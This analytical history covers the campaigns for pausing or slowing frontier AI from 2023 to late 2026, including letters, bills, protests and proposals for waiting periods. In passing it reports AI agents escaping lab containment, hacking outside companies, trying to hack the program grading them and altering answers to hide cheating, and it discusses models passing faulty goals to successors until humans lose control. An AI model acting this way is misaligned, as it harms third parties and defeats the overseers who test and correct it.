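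In 2023 Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had criticised the pause letter for neglecting workers and present harms, and few organisations concerned with either had backed it. The declaration brought such organisations into a coalition with people who feared extinction. A teachers' union can endorse human control of AI out of concern for classrooms, so the list of signatories is poor evidence that they expect a catastrophe. Polls had shown for three years that most Americans favoured a pause, but legislators could ignore them because hardly anyone voted on the issue. The list has political value because unions and religious groups have members, offices and long experience of making legislators pay attention, which the safety groups mostly lacked.

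### Why self-improvement became the central argument

I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965, but for decades nobody could measure it. By 2026 AI companies could measure parts of it, because their models were doing some of the work of AI development. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios there was a better than 60 per cent chance, in his view, that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

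On 4 June Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro set out the evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark admit that this almost certainly overstates the gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. A fairer comparison comes from a test in which Anthropic has each model make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the program three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

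In that test, somebody else had chosen the goal. Researchers also have to decide what is worth trying, and the evidence that models can do this is thinner. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the model's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

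This matters because the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If models do 80 per cent of the research instantly, people still need as long as before for the other 20 per cent, so the research goes at most five times as fast.

| Share of research that models do | Overall speed if they do it ten times as fast | Overall speed if they do it instantly |
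|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit from human labour |

The last few per cent therefore make an enormous difference. People slow the process down as long as they still choose its direction. Once models can choose it too, progress depends on how much computing power the models have and how efficiently they use it.

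Faster research leaves everyone else less time to respond. If it ran ten times as fast, governments that took two years to negotiate a treaty would finish after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. Favaro and Clark also worried that errors could build up. A model with slightly wrong goals might pass them on to the model it trains, and the faults could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. By then people might be relying on models to look for the faults.

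The argument also changes a dispute from 2023, when Nora Belrose opposed a pause partly because she feared that AI's abilities would jump suddenly when it ended. If models can build their successors, such a jump could come without a pause, and slowing down might prevent it.

Favaro and Clark did not claim any of this was certain. They wrote that progress might stall for lack of chips, electricity or new ideas, but thought this unlikely because none of the trends they could measure had flattened. They also wrote that well-aligned models might solve the alignment problem, or be wise enough to stop. The Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller's group, rejects the idea that software improving itself would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system, and pointed out that three years after the first pause letter "humans are still around". That remark does little to rebut the new argument, which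 concerns an ability models did not have in those three years.

### Wanting the option to pause

Favaro and Clark thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. Anthropic wanted people to work out how a pause could be arranged and checked, so that one would be possible if they later decided they needed it. It had not asked anyone to stop, though Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", and many others described the post the same way.

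Anthropic did say that with such a system in place, it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Michaël Trazzi had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind nine months earlier to get a similar statement from Demis Hassabis. Anthropic's statement was softer than the one he sought, because it said the company "expects" to pause but did not promise to.

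Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each with proof that the others had stopped. They considered this harder than arms control, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The inspection systems behind earlier treaties took decades to build, which is a good reason to start before anyone is sure of needing one. It is also why building the ability to pause is a separate decision from using it, and someone who thinks present models are safe can still want the means to stop later ones.

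Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide, but they did not propose answers to any of these questions. Without a trigger, a company can support the option of pausing for years and always conclude that it is too early. The 2023 letter did name a date, but its organisers had no way to check that anyone complied.

Mueller's group repeated its view that no one could enforce a pause on a major power, and it also worried about timing. Two days before the post, the Trump administration had ordered agencies to develop classified tests for frontier models, and developers could give the government early access for up to 30 days. The group feared that Anthropic's warnings would encourage officials to treat AI as a weapon in the competition with China, which would make a joint slowdown less likely.

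### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition, they said, kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, as CNN reported, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company.

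The incident probably brought in signatures, but the idea was older. Anthropic had made nearly the same request in June.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had reached 1,324 when Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote about the letter at the start of August. Besides Amodei and Clark, the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

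Support varied a good deal between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a rough count that takes staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

About 96 per cent of these companies' employees had not signed the letter. This doesn't show that they disagreed with it, since some may never have seen it and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

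The letter of March 2023 came mostly from outsiders, and its list of leading signatories included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its organisers asked laboratories to stop at once and wanted governments to step in only if the laboratories refused. The employees who wrote in 2026 went to a government first and did not ask anyone to stop yet, although CNN reported that they had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development. Neither letter mentions extinction by name, and in both cases the vagueness helped to attract people who disagreed with one another.

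Those disagreements were wide. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop and promised to fight a permanent one. Dean Ball also signed. He had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence the previous October as too vague to become policy, and had since joined OpenAI. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He also thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

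Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024". Its first sentence says that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would not issue a statement about better commutes. He also thought that security measures and oversight would be useless against a self-improving system. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was close to the strongest that so many senior people would sign.

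Limits on "automated AI development" would also be hard to enforce, a problem the signatories did not address. Most earlier plans limited the computation used to train a model. But a company automates its research largely by running models it has already trained, so a cap on training would not prevent this. Slowing the connections between chips would not stop it either, since finished models could still write code and plan experiments. Inspectors would need to know what a company was using its models for internally, and companies guard that information closely.

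### Sanders's letter

On 10 August Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words," he told them. "Pause AI development." *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he based the demand on their companies' published commitments to stop or slow down if their systems became too risky to control. He also cited AI-designed viruses and recent cases of models acting outside the closed environments where companies were testing them.

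Unlike the employees, Sanders asked companies to pause immediately. He appealed to their promises, but this argument was weaker for Anthropic than it would have been a year before, because the company had dropped the unconditional version of its promise in February. OpenAI had just provided a better example by slowing the release of its next model, Astra, after tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities. This showed that a company could delay a valuable product over safety, though a company can still use a model internally, including for research, while its release is delayed.

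Sanders did not write to Google DeepMind or xAI, so if the three companies had complied, their rivals could have carried on. A law would avoid that problem within the United States. He warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not, but there was not yet a bill, and Republicans controlled the Senate.

### What the companies stood to gain

Sceptics thought the companies' warnings were good for business. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, days before its June post. David Sacks, who had advised Donald Trump on AI, mocked the company for predicting disaster while racing ahead: "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Outlook Business, said that Anthropic wanted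 people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take".

Clark answered in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that it is best to "give people a sense of what's coming". That doesn't rule out a commercial motive, but the share sale is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. A warning about self-improving models makes a company look powerful, but investors also learn from it that the company may one day have to stop making its main product. The hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google who signed the July letter also had no obvious reason to help Anthropic sell its shares.

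The sceptics have a better argument from the game, in which both players do better by pausing together than by racing, even with no risk of catastrophe. Companies spending enormous sums to keep up with one another might welcome a slowdown that binds them all, especially if it also holds back newcomers. Competition law ordinarily forbids rivals from making such a deal, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, acknowledged that coordination would raise antitrust problems. These concerns are a reason for governments to set the terms of any slowdown and for outsiders to check it, but they have no bearing on whether self-improving models are dangerous.

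Anthropic's conduct up to August fits either reading. A company that cared only about profit would have dropped a costly promise before it had to keep it, and so would one that sincerely believed a lone pause was useless. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if the company backed rules that it could not later rewrite on its own. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if Anthropic really thought the problem was that no company could stop alone, it should have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei went further in the autumn, calling for a slowdown and then for legislation.

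## Renewed alarm and the response to it, September to December 2026

On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced the bill he had threatened in August. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI, combining the best-known demands of 2023 and 2025. Within ten days the leaders of the four biggest American laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development, a milder measure than the bill proposed, and the risk of human extinction was in the news again.

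### A resignation and an estimate

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but too weak for the pressure around it. His colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and he did not believe private companies should make that decision alone.

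Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considered current models low-risk.

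The estimate was Hubinger's own judgement and can't be checked. It was far above the AI Impacts survey's median of 5 per cent within a century, even though it covered a narrower outcome and only a decade. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1 per cent a year, the same risk as in Charles Jones's example, so even someone who accepts it still has to weigh that risk against the benefits of AI.

The estimate became more alarming as it spread. Foot described warnings of a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which would mean by 2030, whereas Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036.

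Other insiders spoke up that week. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join the testing organisation METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had signed the staff letter in July, wrote that AI "might kill everyone" and that "we need to slow down".

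### Amodei's September call

On 12 September Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

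He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

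Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting training. He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026, he said, were "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Nora Belrose had made a similar objection during the 2023 debate. The objection is fair as applied to laboratory research, but the Future of Life Institute had also wanted the time for governments to write rules. The United States still did not have such rules in 2026, when Amodei was asking for them.

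According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the other companies' leaders answered within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company had been missing from the July letter, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three specified a pace. Their companies had all carried on as before in 2023, so these statements were a change in what the men were willing to say.

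David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to get rules that serve its own interests. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, was suspicious for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed that an unrestrained commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race, and he did not want the industry policing itself.

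Amodei also acknowledged that, under his plan, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. If the lead was only months, as many people in Washington had believed since DeepSeek's R1, American companies couldn't gain that much time without China's cooperation, which Amodei considered the least certain step in the plan.

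### Public attention and the autumn protests

Coxon's post had 104 million views by the following day, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a personal newsletter. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people read it. Sign-ups to the campaign run by PauseAI's British branch are better evidence of a change. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, said "Suddenly the message clicks," and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up in the days after the resignation. The whole of PauseAI had fewer than 300 members in June 2023.

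The autumn's events are good evidence that worried people became more active, but weaker evidence that more people were worried. People who sign up to a campaign are not a representative sample of the public, and YouGov's April poll on extinction was too early to measure any effect of the resignation.

PauseAI protested outside Downing Street in mid-September, on the 15th or 16th (reports differ). IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the demonstration to Hubinger's estimate. The protesters wanted the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI. Miller thought this was easier than fighting climate change, because nobody would have to give up using energy. He was right about consumers, who could keep the models they already had, but investors who had paid for data centres to train the next generation would lose a great deal. The deputy prime minister,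 Louise Haigh, did not offer a pause, but according to Foot she told a trade union conference on the day of the protest that the government should "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology.

In the United States, the organisation Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei on the danger, then accuses the companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. The walkout's 18 partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. For most of these groups, extinction was an additional reason to oppose companies they already distrusted. The coalition was broad, but the list of partners does not show how many people left work or school.

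Irreplaceable modelled itself on the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York in June 1982, far more than the AI protests drew. The organisers credit the 1982 march with making the American and Soviet governments back away from nuclear war. The two governments never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, which suggests that a movement can fail to win its stated demand and still help to change policy.

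About 1,000 people marched in London on Saturday 21 November, more than three times as many as in February. PauseAI's British organiser had estimated that attendance was doubling every seven months, which would have meant a turnout of roughly 700. The march was still very small compared with the tens of thousands of people who had signed up with PauseAI in September by giving an email address.

Another march, on 5 December, drew more on concern about jobs, data centres and corporate power than on fear of extinction. A law that taxed data centres and protected workers might satisfy those concerns while leaving companies free to build superintelligence, and a limit on the most powerful models could satisfy people who fear extinction without protecting jobs. Both groups could support a complete freeze, which helps to explain why organisers chose such a blunt slogan.

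### Whether to stay inside the companies

Yoshua Bengio spent the autumn trying to get governments and his own former students to act. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, he described agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said these acts would have been crimes if a human had committed them. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. They also wanted companies to disclose AI security breaches publicly.

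On 8 October Bengio addressed an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had once played down the danger because he loved the research, and had told himself that somebody else would fix any problems in time.

This reopened the dilemma that Scott Alexander had described in 2022 with his comparison to Exxon and Greenpeace. If careful people leave, the companies will build the same models with less careful staff, but if they stay, they lend the companies their reputation and skill. Coxon's case gives Bengio some support, since by Miller's account one resignation did more for PauseAI than three years of campaigning. But the effect probably depended on surprise, so later resignations would get less attention. Hubinger's reply was also influential because he still worked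 at Anthropic. Bengio's appeal is most persuasive for people like Coxon, who had been making models more capable, and least persuasive for those who look for flaws in them.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The organisers argued that Anthropic was warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the center's statement on extinction in 2023.

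The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI doom. Someone who thought the risk of extinction absurd could sign because Anthropic seemed hypocritical. Like the pause letter, the statement drew signatures from people who would not have agreed on what to do next.

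Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that a leading company can pull others towards better practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. He conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on which effect is larger, and neither he nor his critics have measured them.

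### The White House accord and the midterm elections

The Trump administration responded to the September alarm with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and called the accord "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

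It resembled the promises companies had made in Seoul in 2024, but now the American government was asking for outside evaluators, less than two years after JD Vance's speech in Paris. The White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give the two governments a reason to talk about the same dangers, though it couldn't verify a slowdown.

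Politicians had grown tired of the AI companies' leaders by late October, when *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that the executives were becoming a "monumental political liability". Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, chiefly on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. According to an analysis in Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The analysis also found that political groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups supporting safety rules did well.

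For three years legislators had been able to ignore majorities in favour of a pause because so few people voted on AI. The midterms gave them less reason to do so, but did not remove it entirely. A candidate who wins votes by attacking data centres has no mandate to restrict frontier models, but a new Congress that is writing an AI bill anyway could include such restrictions with little extra political risk.

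Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed and thought a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction".

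### Amodei's November plan

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, with the new Congress about to write its agenda. He proposed that AI legislation should follow five principles:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
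- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI's capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle went well beyond California's vetoed 2024 bill, which would not have required government approval before training. It also went beyond Anthropic's own policy, under which the company judged itself. Amodei now wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single defector could put the public at risk.

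For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. This fills a gap in the July staff letter, which had not explained how anyone would limit automated research.

Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits were great, and he believed that developers could build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. That promise is even looser than the one Anthropic withdrew in February, since it depends on what the company's leaders believe and includes no test that would change their minds. His opposition to a pause also seems to conflict with the company's June post,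 in which Anthropic welcomed the option of a temporary pause and said it expected to join one if its rivals verifiably did. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks the option is worth having but does not expect to want a pause soon.

Anthropic took some steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones, and it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Reuters pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) that 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended for everybody. This gap is to be expected from the game described earlier, in which a company will accept a long delay only if its rivals have to wait too.

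Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal the same day. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Altman had not signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and this proposal was closer to it than anything he had previously endorsed. But it would still let companies build superintelligence in stages, and regulators would need a way to measure intelligence above the human level, which nobody has.

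### How much time a waiting period would buy

Within two days, critics who wanted a slower pace had calculated the effect of Amodei's waiting period. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published his estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

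| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are modest because a company keeps working with its previous model while it waits. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the company loses ten days in each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, it would lose 30 days. The rule slows research most when models are improving fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

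Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. On Gould and Bostock's figures, his 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that time. If the time gained stayed roughly proportional to the wait, a company would have to hold back each new model for about six months to gain one year. The agency in Amodei's plan could order a wait that long, but this would conflict with his other condition, that American companies must not slow down by more than their lead over China.

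Even these estimates are generous, because Lifland assumed that the wait, starting in January 2027, would apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law counted them together. Lifland calculated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days, because other research continued. He suspected that his model slightly underestimated this effect.

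Lifland supported most of Amodei's other principles but preferred to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because officials can measure it, while a decision to block a model because of its risk will always be open to dispute. He also thought many years of slower progress were necessary, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

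The mathematician Olle Häggström wanted the industry to stop altogether. In September he had compared it to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who suggests slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). His comparison assumes that the driver can't see the edge at any speed. Amodei believes that slowing down makes the danger easier to see, because researchers have more time to study models that already misbehave. Neither man can be sure how much warning researchers will get from those models before someone builds one that people can't stop. If slowing down helps only by giving researchers time, a delay of a few weeks can't help very much.

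### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the other side. He called it obvious regulatory capture, because testing and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies can't. He worried particularly about the many small custom models businesses build for their own use.

The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei proposed rules for frontier models, and a business that adapts a small model to answer customers' emails is not training a frontier model. A badly written definition could still cover that business, and large companies' lobbyists would have more influence over the wording than small companies' would. Exempting small models also has a drawback. As VandeHei and Allen observe, safety advocates have long worried about models that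 people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

The speed limit is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it mainly restrains whoever is ahead. A company that had just built the best model could not use it in its research for two or three months, while competitors caught up. The fixed costs of testing fit Sacks's theory better, and legislators could address that part of his complaint by having the government pay for the tests.

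Anthropic also partly met Sacks's September challenge by adopting evaluators, a short wait and a delayed training run before any law required them. But these sacrifices were small, and the company had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. VandeHei and Allen cite a report by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

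### Burnham's proposal

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day.

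The G20 includes both the United States and China, and a limit on frontier development would achieve little without them. Burnham also stated the fear of losing control more directly than the governments at Bletchley Park had in 2023. But he did not propose a pause or a compute threshold, and every company already claims to follow the principle that "humans must always control AI". The compact would restrain developers only if governments agreed on what counts as losing control and what happens to a company that risks it.

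Britain still had none of the binding rules that Labour had promised in 2024. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles first. A reasonable argument for that order is that a rule that applied only in Britain would do little about models trained in California. Waiting for international principles also lets the government postpone a difficult law until twenty of the world's largest economies have agreed on them.

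### The demands and what came of them

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws" in response to it. The table lists the main demands made since 2023 and what governments and companies had done about them by early December 2026.

| Demand | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, or a moratorium if companies refused (March 2023) | Future of Life Institute | Never adopted |
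| Lasting rules on audits, liability and computing power (March 2023) | Future of Life Institute | Partly met by European duties for developers of the largest models and a Californian law on safety frameworks and incident reports; no comparable US federal law |
| Ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (October 2025) | Future of Life Institute | Never adopted |
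| US–China treaty limiting training runs and supervising chips (November 2025) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No treaty |
| American support for tools to slow automated AI development (July 2026) | Staff of AI companies | Steps towards an incident hotline with China; no system for verifying a slowdown |
| Ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI (September 2026) | Sanders and Casar | Bill introduced, not passed |
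| International regulator and publication of AI security breaches (October 2026) | Hinton, Bengio and 400 scientists | No regulator |
| Compulsory testing, power to block training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days (November 2026) | Amodei | No law; a voluntary White House accord, and a 14-day wait at Anthropic |
| International agreement that humans must keep control of AI (November 2026) | Burnham | Proposed for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
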